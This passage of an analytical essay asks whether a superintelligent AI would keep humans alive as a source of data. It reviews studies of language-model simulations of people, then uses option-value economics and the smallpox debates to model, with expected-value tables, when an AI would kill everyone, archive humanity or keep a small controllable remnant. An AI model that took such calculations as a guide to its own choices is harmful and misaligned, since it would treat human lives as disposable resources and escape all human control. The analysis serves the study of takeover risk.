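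None of this evidence helped with the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture people's stated values better than their behaviour when money is at stake. An AI that had filmed people's behaviour might do better.

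*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this research the strongest evidence so far that a simulation can match a particular person, but points out that the test is narrow. The test compares recorded answers, so it doesn't show whether the person's family could tell the two apart in conversation, or whether the simulation would still match the person years later.

### Twins that resemble everyone

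Several companies now sell "digital twins", simulations of particular people, for market research. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset for building them, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted held-out answers 87% as accurately as people repeated their own answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies. They recorded 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and compared each of the 1,784 participants with their twin. A twin that was one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833 for accuracy. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

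| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, but it answered as a language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given the 500 answers and twins given 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. Changing the language model or its settings never raised the correlation above 0.232.

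Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared answers across questions for each person. Suppose everyone rates honesty highly and cruelty very low. A model that predicted the same two ratings for everyone would score very well by that measure, but zero by Peng and colleagues' measure, which compares answers across people for each question.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages missed the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which is roughly the error you would expect from averaging the answers of only ten randomly chosen people.

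The most worrying result for replacing people with simulations concerns the default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option. The simulated twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the language model had read about the classic experiment. A simulation can look right because it repeats what psychologists have written about people, and experimenters can detect this only by running new experiments.

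Later work has answered some of these criticisms. In Park and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 200 people, simulations given both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study based on a European survey in which simulations recovered almost nothing about individuals, however well they matched the overall results. It also cites a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which the models matched individuals consistently but modestly and reproduced only about half of the cultural differences examined.

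### A model of human choices

Language models can also learn directly from records of people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They converted the data to text and trained Meta's Llama model further on it. The resulting model, Centaur, assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices that new participants made (a geometric average, calculated from the paper's scores). Specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments assigned them about 57%, and Llama without the extra training about 56%.

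Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those in its training data, such as a logical reasoning test. Its training data included an experiment framed as a story about spaceships, and it still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets.

Critics soon found that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and halfway through the game the odds swap without warning. People notice after several turns and change machines. A program that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every turn, because people rarely switch. But if the program plays by itself, it may never switch, even after the odds change.

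When the researchers let Centaur play by itself, it switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. In another game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't, although Binz and colleagues, who summarised its play differently, had found its play similar to people's. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, it made far more mistakes than people do.

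Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to press the letter J every time. A person would press J, but Centaur still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, and more accurately than the specialised models did. On two of the four tasks it beat those models even when it saw only the sequence of earlier choices. Without the original instructions it did worse, so it was using them to some extent, but much of its success came from statistical patterns in the data.

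*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is on its way to becoming a model of behaviour without cognition, since it includes no account of how people reach their choices. This wouldn't matter to an AI that only wanted to predict which button people will press, as long as the predictions were good. But an AI trying to work out which human habits other evolved species might share would have to know why people have them.

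An imperfect simulation of people can still help researchers find theories of how people behave. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. The agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur instead of people, and rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. The best theory's prediction of the share of people who chose each product was typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for a standard textbook theory. Theories that the agents had found by experimenting on people were off by about 13, but they had an advantage because the agents had derived them from those same ten experiments.

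The simulation doesn't imitate people exactly, but it succeeded here because it only had to be right where rival theories disagreed. Jagadish and colleagues still recommend switching to real people when the theories become hard to tell apart or the experiments become unlike anything in the simulator's training data.

### The best results of 2026

A more intelligent model is not necessarily better at imitating people. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on 63 studies and tested on 15 others. Chiron's simulated populations matched the spread of human answers with an average error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for four other models. The three most advanced models in the comparison all exaggerated the experiments' effects more than a much smaller one did. In one study they gave every simulated person in a group the same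 answer.

Peng and colleagues had noticed something similar, which they call hyper-rationality. Their twins correctly answered factual questions that real people got wrong. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which a product becomes more popular when a similar but worse one is offered beside it. Developers train commercial models to be correct and helpful, which probably explains these differences from real people. A superintelligence that wanted to imitate human mistakes could train a model for that purpose, as Chiron's developers did.

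Simulations of whole populations can now be very accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for a simulated poll to match the real one. After seeing a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of about 3.3% on new questions. The paper's own model, small enough to run on a laptop, had 4.7%.

Errors like these are low partly because groups within a country often answer alike. On another set of questions, the paper's model was off by 4.5%, while assuming that every group answered like the whole country had an error of 5.6%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with individuals' personality scores. Many models had a low average error because they predicted scores close to a typical person's every time.

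So present simulations model groups well but individuals poorly. An AI that wanted to know what evolved minds are generally like would care more about the groups. It would also have far better material than a two-hour interview, including films of whole lives. These studies show that S, the value of the best substitute, is already well above zero for some questions, but they can't show how close a superintelligence could bring it to K.

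### Can a life be shortened?

Dekan argues in *AI Needs Us?* that even a superintelligence could not summarise or forecast people. He starts from the saying that a map is not the territory, then draws on ideas from computer science and physics.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Fewer than one in 500 of all possible lists of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

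People sleep at night, use the same few thousand words and take the same route to work. These patterns count against Dekan's suggestion that a human life may be like a series of coin tosses, so that only a program as long as the life could capture it fully. Zheng and Meister estimate that everything someone consciously does in 80 years would fit into about two gigabytes.

Even if he were right, the AI wouldn't necessarily need living people, because data that can't be compressed can still be copied. A recording of a million coin tosses preserves every result, so the coin is no longer needed. High complexity makes the record bigger, but that matters little to an AI that could store a record of everybody in a few tons of material.

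The AI may not want an exact record. A list of the results of a million fair coin tosses is long, but the instruction "toss a fair coin a million times" is very short, and anyone who follows it will get a list just as typical as the original. Similarly, a program that produces lives like ours could be much shorter than a description of any one life. Park and colleagues want to reproduce particular people, but an AI studying evolved minds would mostly need the program.

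### Letting people run

Dekan's next idea is computational irreducibility, a term he takes from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out how it ends than to work through every step. A planet's orbit is reducible to a good approximation, because a formula gives the planet's position a thousand years from now without calculating the positions in between. Some very simple patterns of black and white squares, in which a fixed rule determines each row from the one above, seem to be irreducible. Nobody knows how to find the millionth row without first working out nearly all the rows before it.

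Human society may well be computationally irreducible. If so, an AI that wanted to know exactly what people would do next would have to run the whole process, though not necessarily in living bodies. Irreducibility fixes how many steps the process takes, but not what carries them out or how fast. A cellular automaton, for example, produces the same pattern of squares whether a person works it out on paper or a computer does.

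Studying living people could even be slower than simulating them. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. If an AI could simulate people a thousand times faster than they live, it could watch a 25-year generation grow up in about nine days. The simulations might have to be very detailed, perhaps emulations of scanned brains. Dekan worries that such simulations would be conscious and that switching them off would kill them, but this would deter only an AI with moral scruples.

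An irreducible process can also have predictable features. Nobody can work out where each molecule in a balloon will be in a minute, but the pressure is easy to calculate. The simulations of European populations are a little like this, since they can predict how many people will agree with a statement without predicting which ones will.

### One future or many

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts grow so quickly that they soon change the outcome. Dekan gives the example of billiard balls, where predicting the ninth collision requires accounting for the gravity of someone standing next to the table. By the 56th, according to a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, you have to account for every particle in the universe. If people are as sensitive to small differences, no measurement could be precise enough for an AI to forecast the future of humanity.

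This rules out forecasting one particular future, but the AI could sample many. Weather forecasters already run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains. An AI could simulate a society a thousand times and find that 30% of the runs end in a major war. The sampling error would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. By keeping the real humanity and watching it, the AI would see one outcome, and chance would decide which. If it wanted to know how technological species usually develop, the thousand runs would be more useful, provided that the model was right.

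In reply, Dekan accepts that a rough model would do for routine purposes, but argues that rare events, such as a small unforeseen invention, often shape complex systems. If one society in a million would make a particular invention, an AI that watched a single humanity would almost certainly never see it, while an AI that ran 4.6 million simulations would have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. But a simulation can produce only what its rules allow, and an AI has the least evidence about those rules in the rarest cases. The twins' failure in the new default experiment is a small example of this problem.

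Unpredictability is not enough to make something worth studying, as the critic who brought up the digits of pi pointed out. Nobody can know the next undiscovered digit without computing it, but hardly any goal requires knowing it. Engineers navigate spacecraft between planets using pi to about 15 decimal places. Dekan answers that a superintelligence would prefer complex subjects, but this runs into the noisy TV problem, because by Kolmogorov complexity the most complex thing of any given size is random static.

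### Checking against the originals

Sampling many futures, or running an irreducible process on a computer, works only if the model follows the right rules. The AI can't learn whether it does from the model alone, so it has to calibrate the model by comparing its predictions with what real people do and correcting it until they match. In the discussion under his post, Dekan doubted that an AI could calibrate a simulation of humanity. A commenter made the better point that even if it could, it would need real people to check the simulation against.

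This is the strongest part of the argument, and experiments with language models support it. The digital twins seemed convincing until researchers compared their answers with the original people's answers to new questions.

The usual reply is that calibration comes to an end. How soon it ends depends on what the AI wants to predict. Suppose that a simulation makes n predictions and gets all of them right. Statisticians can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

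3 / n

so three million correct predictions in a row would put the rate below one in a million. If eight billion people each made a hundred observable choices a day, an AI could run 800 billion such tests every day. For ordinary behaviour, it might finish within a week.

The people wouldn't have to be alive when the AI ran the tests. Binz and colleagues kept the data from 10% of their participants out of Centaur's training and used it afterwards to check the model. An AI could do the same with films of people who had died. It would use up this material, though, because once it had corrected the model to fit a film, it could no longer use that film as a test.

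The bigger weakness of the reply is that 3/n applies only to situations like the ones in the tests. A model that had predicted a trillion choices in shops and offices might still be wrong about people who live for 500 years, or who have just met an alien species. No archive covers such situations, so the AI would have to put real people into them, or into something similar, and see what they did. It would have a reason to keep some humans as long as it had questions of this kind whose answers could change its decisions.

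A superintelligence would have to test only about 10,000 of the world's eight billion people to measure what share of them react in a certain way, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

A simulation calibrated on this century's people would be out of date in the next only if people were still alive and had changed. If the AI had killed everyone, there would be no later generation for the simulation to misrepresent.

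The commenter who wanted an original for verification also suggested that the AI might run "physical simulations", perhaps thousands of real planets where real people lived under an artificial sky. These would provide living humans, new situations and many separate societies at once. The inhabitants would not need to include anyone alive today.

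## Once humanity is recorded, is there any reason left to keep it alive?

An AI that had scanned people's brains, filmed their lives and tested its simulations against them would know most of what people are like today, but it wouldn't know what they were going to do next. It could record what people are like today once and keep the record, but new information about what they do would stop coming when they died.

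A record of humanity would include the genomes, memories, languages and habits that exist when it is made. Living people would keep adding to these, with about 130 million births a year and new songs, quarrels and inventions. Once an AI had the record, it would still have a reason to keep people alive to learn from them only if the new data were worth more to it than the resources people use.

### How long would studying people be worthwhile?

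Suppose that studying people is worth 100 units to the AI in the first year, and that this value falls continuously at 10% a year as the AI runs out of things to learn. Suppose also that keeping people alive takes 1 unit a year in energy, land and guards. After t years, a year of study is worth

100 × e^(−0.1t) + F

where F is the yearly value of the new things people do. If F is zero, the value falls to 1 after about 46 years. By then the AI has learned 990 of the 1,000 units that the stock could ever give it, and learning the last 10 would take more in upkeep than they are worth.

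Changing the invented numbers shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | When the motive ends |
|---|---|
| As above, with no new knowledge from the flow | 46 years |
| Study is worth 100 million units in the first year | 184 years |
| The value falls at 1% a year | 460 years |
| The value falls ten times as fast as in the first row | under 5 years |
| The flow is worth 0.5 units a year | 53 years |
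| The flow is worth 0.9 units a year | 69 years |
| The flow is worth more than 1 unit a year | never |

Making people a million times more interesting at the start extends the AI's motive to keep them alive by only 138 years, so claims about how rich and complex humans are do little for the learning argument in the long run. The AI's speed of learning matters more, but only the flow of new information from living people can make the motive permanent.

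This calculation assumes the AI has to study people while they are alive, which favors keeping them alive. If the AI first made records that held 99% of the value, living people would be worth only 1 unit in the first year and less after that, so it would have no reason to wait.

In another way the calculation is too harsh, because it counts the upkeep of all eight billion people. Ten thousand people would need about a millionth of a unit each year. If they could teach the AI as much as everyone else together, which they couldn't, the motive would last about 180 years without any flow. A flow worth slightly more than a millionth of a unit would then make it permanent. So the motive is likely to last longest for a small group.

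It's hard to say what F would be. Most of what people do tomorrow will resemble what they did yesterday, and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from watching that behavior once the agent knew the laws behind it. People are most likely to do something new when their circumstances are new, and the AI would control their circumstances. Ten thousand people in a sealed habitat, living as their parents did, might produce almost nothing worth recording.

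### Why an irreversible act should wait

The AI might also be wrong about F. It could kill everyone and discover a thousand years later that it needed them.

Economists worked out how to reason about such mistakes while studying the environment. A government can put off building a dam and still build it later, but it can't get back a valley that the dam has flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, independently showed that waiting has extra value if the government may learn more about the valley in the meantime. This is true even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

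Many economists now call this extra value quasi-option value, because "option value" can also refer to a different value that comes from people's dislike of risk. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, says quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an action that can't be undone, and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose an AI gains 1 unit per century by using people's resources for something else. There is a 10% chance that people will be useful next century, in which case having them alive will be worth 15 units. The AI will find out at the end of this century whether they will be useful.

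| What the AI does | This century | Next century, if people are useful | Next century, if they aren't | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps everyone, whatever it learns | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Waits, then decides | 0 | 15 | 1 | 2.4 |

If the AI had to make a permanent choice today, it would kill everyone. Because it can wait and learn, it does better by sparing them for a century. The option value is 0.9 units, the difference between what sparing people is worth with and without the chance to change its mind. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this differs from the value of information in the whole decision. The value of information is only 0.4 here, because an AI that couldn't learn would kill everyone and get 2, rather than spare them and get 1.5.

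Without the opportunity to learn, the AI would keep people alive only if they had more than a 13% chance of being useful, but with it, a chance of just over 7% is enough. However, the AI is only postponing its decision, and in nine cases out of ten it kills everyone a century later.

### People, a remnant, a freezer or a file

Miller and colleagues begin their open letter to a future superintelligence with an argument from option value. They point out that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, so it might discover a reason to want people. They ask whether it is sure that keeping people would use more resources than killing them and bringing them back. If it is determined to kill people, they ask it to first make sure it could revive them.

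The writer who published a reply arguing against preserving humanity complained that they had offered no mathematics. The example above can supply some. Suppose the AI kills everyone now but keeps an archive from which it can restore humanity for 5 units. It gains 1 unit this century. Next century it gains 1 unit if people aren't useful and 10 if they are, so its expected total is 2.9 units, more than the 2.4 it gets by waiting. Restoring people takes far more than keeping them alive for a century, but the AI has to do it in only one case out of ten. The archive is the better choice whenever

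p × r < c

where p is the chance that the AI will need people, r is what it takes to restore them, and c is what it gains by not keeping them alive until then. In the example, r would have to exceed 10 units for waiting to win. This is bad news for the letter, because the less likely people are to be useful, the easier it is for an archive to replace them.

The same critic accepted that an AI might want to hedge against a later discovery, but thought it would need only a few thousand people. He wrote that nobody has to keep a billion three-toed sloths to conserve the species. He would put the survivors in a rotating space station, where the AI could turn off the life support if they rebelled. To study dreams or hallucinations, it could keep living brains without bodies. He recommended sterilising Earth once the AI had extracted everything of value from it, including its genetic novelty.

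He exaggerates how dangerous and cruel people are, but his point about numbers is sound. Option value depends on which possibilities remain open, and eight billion people don't keep open a million times as many possibilities as eight thousand do. A population of 5,000 growing at 2% a year would reach eight billion in about 720 years. That is a short delay for an AI with billions of years ahead of it, though the resulting societies would differ from today's.

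Arrow, Fisher and Henry's simplest results concern all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to flood a valley. Hanemann warned that some conclusions change when there is a continuous range between full development and none. An AI has such a range:

| What the AI keeps | What it could still find out | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, alive | Anything that people and their societies can reveal | The other uses of the resources |
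| A few thousand people | How people react to new situations and, after centuries of growth, how large societies behave | Nearly all present individuals, languages and cultures |
| Frozen brains and cells | Whatever later instruments can find in the tissue, and what new people grown from it would do | Living culture, unless it can also revive or emulate the brains |
| A file | What the recordings contain, and what an accurate emulation would do | Every detail that nobody recorded |

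A careful AI could combine the last three and still use a tiny share of the resources that everyone now alive requires.

One reader replied to Miller and colleagues by writing as an AI that wanted only to make "squiggles", another stand-in for paperclips. This AI would probably keep people "in some form" for a while, because they would use few resources. But its top priority would be working out the best strategy, and it would eventually be able to think of everything, so its uncertainty wouldn't protect people for long.

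The reader is right about uses that the AI could discover by thinking, but it couldn't work out what aliens are like that way if it had never met any. That uncertainty could last for millions of years, since probes can't travel faster than light. People would benefit from the delay only if the AI kept them alive during it, and preserving them "in some form" could mean keeping them frozen.

### Forty years of arguing about smallpox

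Governments have faced a version of this choice with the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and by the end of 1983 the only known stocks were in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow.

In May 1990 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, proposed replacing the smallpox virus with a record of it. BioWorld reported that he told the WHO's member states that scientists could sequence its entire genome within three years, and that laboratories should then destroy their stocks. A WHO committee set 31 December 1993 as the date for destroying them, provided there was enough sequence data and scientists had no serious objections.

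Researchers finished sequencing one of the most virulent smallpox strains in time for the planned destruction of the virus, but scientists still objected to destroying it. About 1,000 virologists attended a conference in Glasgow where, according to The Independent, five speakers supported destruction and five opposed it. Most of the opponents argued that the virus could still teach scientists about other viruses, and perhaps about diseases such as AIDS. The WHO postponed the destruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox Virus Granted New Life* attributed the delay partly to the outcry and partly to genetic maps that "did not yield enough information".

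Two decades of votes and delays followed. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), many countries that had recently suffered from smallpox wanted to destroy the stocks before the virus could escape. Opponents feared losing material that could show how the virus causes disease in people, and setting a precedent for deliberately destroying an archived species. The WHO's committee voted unanimously for destruction in 1994. In January 1999, five of its nine members wanted to destroy the stocks immediately, two after a review in five years, and two wanted to keep them indefinitely.

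President Clinton then decided to keep the American stock. One of his advisers explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Refuses to Destroy Its Rare Smallpox Stocks* that nobody could be certain the two declared stocks were the only ones. In 2002 health ministers agreed to keep both stocks and set no deadline for destroying them, according to VOA's *UN Health Agency Will Not Destroy Remaining Smallpox Stocks* (2002).

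The sequence also became an argument against destroying the virus, which Sullivan probably hadn't intended. Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks* explains that scientists saw no reason to bother destroying a virus that a skilled laboratory could now recreate. The physician Gareth Williams drew the opposite conclusion in 2014. The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* quotes his view that the sequences had made the intact virus "pretty redundant as a research tool" and that the stocks had contributed little to science in 30 years. Other researchers had urged the WHO that same month to keep the stocks because important work remained.

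By 2018 the WHO's advisers had begun to judge the need for live smallpox virus separately for each use. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that most saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies already under way. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, and most thought new antiviral drugs still did. So the record of the virus was good enough for some purposes but not others, and the advisers could tell which only by considering each one.

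Scientists once accepted a record in place of the smallpox virus itself. In June 2014, forgotten vials turned up in an American facility, and six contained live virus. Scientists sequenced all six and then destroyed them. One held a previously unknown strain, so the existing records had been incomplete, and no one could have discovered this by reading them.

The United States still keeps its stocks of smallpox virus at a laboratory in Atlanta, which WHO inspectors visited in April and May 2026. Russia still keeps its stocks at a laboratory in Siberia, where it moved them from Moscow in 1994. According to a WHO progress report, member states noted in 2024 that WHO-supervised smallpox research had helped in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease. The first global mpox emergency began in 2022, more than 28 years after the date officials had set for destroying the smallpox stocks. People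 who wanted to keep the stocks as a precaution can cite this, although the report doesn't show how much of the help depended on live virus.

The dispute supports Miller and colleagues in one respect. People who had the genome still found questions they couldn't answer with it, and each postponement left them free to destroy the virus later. But they kept the virus in freezers, and the closest equivalent for people is frozen tissue. Nobody proposed letting smallpox circulate so that scientists could keep studying it, though they would have learned much more from an epidemic than from vials.

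Governments also had a reason to keep the smallpox virus that an AI might not have for keeping people. They feared that someone might release smallpox from an undeclared stock, and they wanted drugs and vaccines ready. According to Scientific American, the WHO emphasised that science alone couldn't justify keeping the virus and that research needed real benefits for public health. An AI that had killed everyone would have little to fear from humans, so it would have only the scientific reason left.

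### A ferret from the freezer

Frozen cells can sometimes restore genetic variation that a species has lost. The black-footed ferret, a small North American predator that eats prairie dogs, nearly died out in the 1980s. Biologists had caught the last 18 known animals by 1987, and the population they bred descends from only seven of them. A female named Willa died in 1988 without leaving descendants in that population, but scientists had frozen some of her cells.

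In December 2020 a domestic ferret gave birth to Elizabeth Ann, a clone of Willa. Elizabeth Ann never had young, but Antonia, a later clone, mated with a black-footed ferret and had kits in 2024. Willa's cells thus returned genes to the species more than 35 years after the last animal with that combination of genes had died.

The scientists needed more than frozen cells, though. They needed domestic ferrets to provide eggs and wombs, and Antonia needed a mate of her own species. Captive ferrets also have to practise hunting prairie dogs before biologists release them, because cells don't store that experience. People learn far more from one another than ferrets do, so an AI that grew people from frozen cells would have to provide even more of what cells leave out.

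A small living population with a large freezer would avoid most of these problems. One gram of tissue from every living person would total 8,000 tons, and a few thousand people could pass on any of those genes whenever the AI wanted. This would preserve the species very well, but it would do nothing for the people who gave the samples, just as cloning Willa produced Elizabeth Ann, who had her genes but none of her memories.

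### An AI that cared about history

Some people hope that an AI would keep us because we made it, whether or not it had any other use for us. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is very unlikely, and they don't think it would save anyone even if it happened. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI that wanted to preserve its history might keep human brains "in amber", or a digital file describing how people's atoms used to fit together. It might occasionally run emulations of people in a controlled setting.

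The most plausible way Yudkowsky and Soares can imagine for humanity to go on living after such an AI takes over depends on the AI having kept records of Earth. Its probes meet distant aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens want to buy a copy of the records, which they use to run digital humans for their own purposes. The humans in this alien zoo can then debate whether "everyone died". Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

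The story also suggests that files are easier to trade than living people, which matters because of option value. An AI can sell the same file to a thousand buyers and still have it, but it would have to raise and transport living people for each buyer.

Yudkowsky and Soares may be too quick to assume that a record would satisfy an AI that loved history. Museums keep original objects even when they have excellent copies, and an AI might likewise want the originals. But a museum can keep its originals in glass cases, while people who want a craft to survive make sure that someone goes on practising it. An AI would have a reason to keep people alive for history's sake only if it valued human history in this second way, as something that should continue. Few of the ways an AI might come to care about its origins would lead to that preference.

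### What would make the motive last

For an AI with an unrelated goal, new questions would have to keep coming up that only living people could answer. Suppose one comes up every T years on average, the answer is worth q, and restoring people from an archive takes r. If keeping them alive takes u units a year, the AI should do so between questions only when

u × T < q and u × T < r

If keeping people alive takes 1 unit of resources a year and a question that requires them comes up once a century, keeping them alive in between is worthwhile only if the answer is worth more than 100 units and restoring people would also take more than 100. If such a question comes up only once in a million years, both thresholds rise to a million, and the AI would almost certainly do better to restore people when it needed them and stop keeping them alive afterward.

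The AI would probably have frequent questions for living humans only if it kept encountering situations that its simulations couldn't handle, since it could calibrate the simulations for ordinary behaviour quite quickly. Regular contact with many alien societies might provide enough of these situations. Urgency could be another reason to keep people alive, because children take years to grow up, and an AI with an alien fleet approaching might not have time to restart humanity. But an AI that expected such emergencies could avoid the delay by keeping a small population or emulations it had already tested.

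The AI would also have to keep doubting its archive, and would have less reason to doubt it each time a revived or emulated person behaved like the people still alive.

None of this applies to an AI whose final goal is to see what actual people go on to do. For such an AI, F could stay above the upkeep indefinitely, because a simulation wouldn't satisfy that goal. Musk's wish for an AI that cares how humanity might evolve comes closest to this, but a general drive to understand the universe is a different goal, and so is Schmidhuber's curiosity, which fades as the AI learns.

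In 1995, American advisers reviewing the smallpox stocks wanted to delay destroying them until researchers had answered specific questions about drugs, vaccines and animal models. They said that if the government couldn't give that research enough priority to finish it within three to five years, it should conclude that it needed neither the research nor the virus. By the same test, an AI that had gone centuries without asking people anything could conclude that it no longer needed them as a source of data.

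## How have humans treated the animals they study, and what would that mean for people?

Humans keep millions of animals in order to learn from them. Scientists have decided they no longer need chimpanzees for research, so we know what humans did with these animals after the research ended. The comparison with an AI is imperfect, because many people care about animals and the learning argument concerns an AI that doesn't care about people. To use the comparison, we have to work out how much of the animals' protection came from scientific interest and how much from people who cared about them.

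### Laboratory animals today

Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). That is the fewest under the present law, which dates from 1986. A procedure is anything that might hurt an animal at least as much as a needle does, so the figure leaves out research in which scientists only watch the animals. The Home Office classes about 1% of the procedures as severe.

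Experiments made up 52% of the procedures. Laboratories carried out the rest to create and breed animals with altered genes, mostly mice, and 85% of that work maintained existing strains. The 1,845 monkeys first used in 2025 came from breeding colonies, not the wild. So scientists who experiment on animals mostly breed the subjects they want.

Horses are probably the closest parallel to people who supply training data in exchange for being kept alive. Laboratories carried out 12,101 procedures on horses in 2025, many of them to collect blood for laboratory products, but only 100 horses and other equids were new to research that year. Because a horse can give blood repeatedly, laboratories have a reason to keep it alive, but no reason to keep more horses than the demand for blood requires.

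Laboratories can also preserve a strain of animals without keeping any of them alive. If researchers don't expect to need a strain of mice for a while, they can save money by freezing its embryos or sperm and stopping breeding.

### Replacing animals

British scientists work under three principles, which the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) calls the 3Rs. An AI that was indifferent to its subjects would have its own reasons to follow two of them:

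| Principle | What it asks of scientists | Would an indifferent AI follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Use a sound method without animals where there is one | Yes, if the other method takes fewer resources |
| Reduction | Use as few animals as the study needs | Yes, for the same reason |
| Refinement | Minimise pain and distress | Only where pain or distress would spoil the results |

UK law already forbids experiments on animals where a validated alternative exists. According to the government's strategy, an alternative has to supply the information needed for the right decision about a drug or a chemical, but it doesn't have to reproduce everything an animal study shows. This is close to the idea of value of information, which measures information by how much it improves a decision. Skin cells in a dish can't show loss of appetite or a limp, but if they reliably show whether a cream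 irritates skin, they can replace a rabbit in that test.

In November 2025 the UK government set dates for some of these replacements. In *Animal testing to be phased out faster as UK unveils roadmap*, it promised to end regulatory animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026 and said it expected researchers to stop testing the strength of botox on mice by 2027. It also aims to halve the use of dogs and monkeys in heart-safety studies by 2030, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Some academics called the targets unrealistic and arbitrary in Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn*.

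By August 2026 the UK government had committed £20 million to a centre in Cambridge that will grow miniature organs from patients' cells, according to its *Patients to benefit from faster access to medicines as UK moves away*. It is too early to see much effect on animal use. In 2025, procedures on monkeys rose by 15% and procedures on dogs by 9%. Most of these were tests for regulators, who still often ask for data from whole animals.

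The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, announced in April 2025 that it would phase out its requirement for animal tests of monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces the words "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". Companies may still use animals, and the rule doesn't change how much evidence they need.

Scientists who develop alternatives to animal research doubt that these methods can fully replace it. The Economist's *A bipartisan coalition is taking aim at animal research* cites a 2023 conclusion by the American national academies that such methods can't reproduce how several organs interact in a living animal. It quotes the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pasca, who builds such models: "Replacing is just simply not on the table". Human scientists may need animals for a long time, but a superintelligence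 would presumably build much better substitutes much sooner.

The FDA said its plan would make drugs safer, speed up approval, lower costs and reduce the number of animals used in experiments. An AI would share the first three reasons in some form. But when a laboratory replaces mice, it mostly stops breeding new ones, so mice that would have suffered are never born. People already exist, so an AI that replaced them with a better method would have to either keep supporting people it no longer needed or get rid of them. American scientists faced that choice with chimpanzees.

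### The chimpanzees that science no longer needed

In 1986 the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research. The chimpanzees were poor subjects because HIV rarely made them ill, and by the mid-1990s laboratories had more of them than they wanted. A chimpanzee can live for 50 years or more in captivity, so somebody would have to pay for the surplus animals' care for decades.

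In 2000, Congress passed the CHIMP Act, which set up a national sanctuary for chimpanzees. The law forbade euthanizing an animal there unless this was in its own interest. The sanctuary, Chimp Haven, is in Louisiana.

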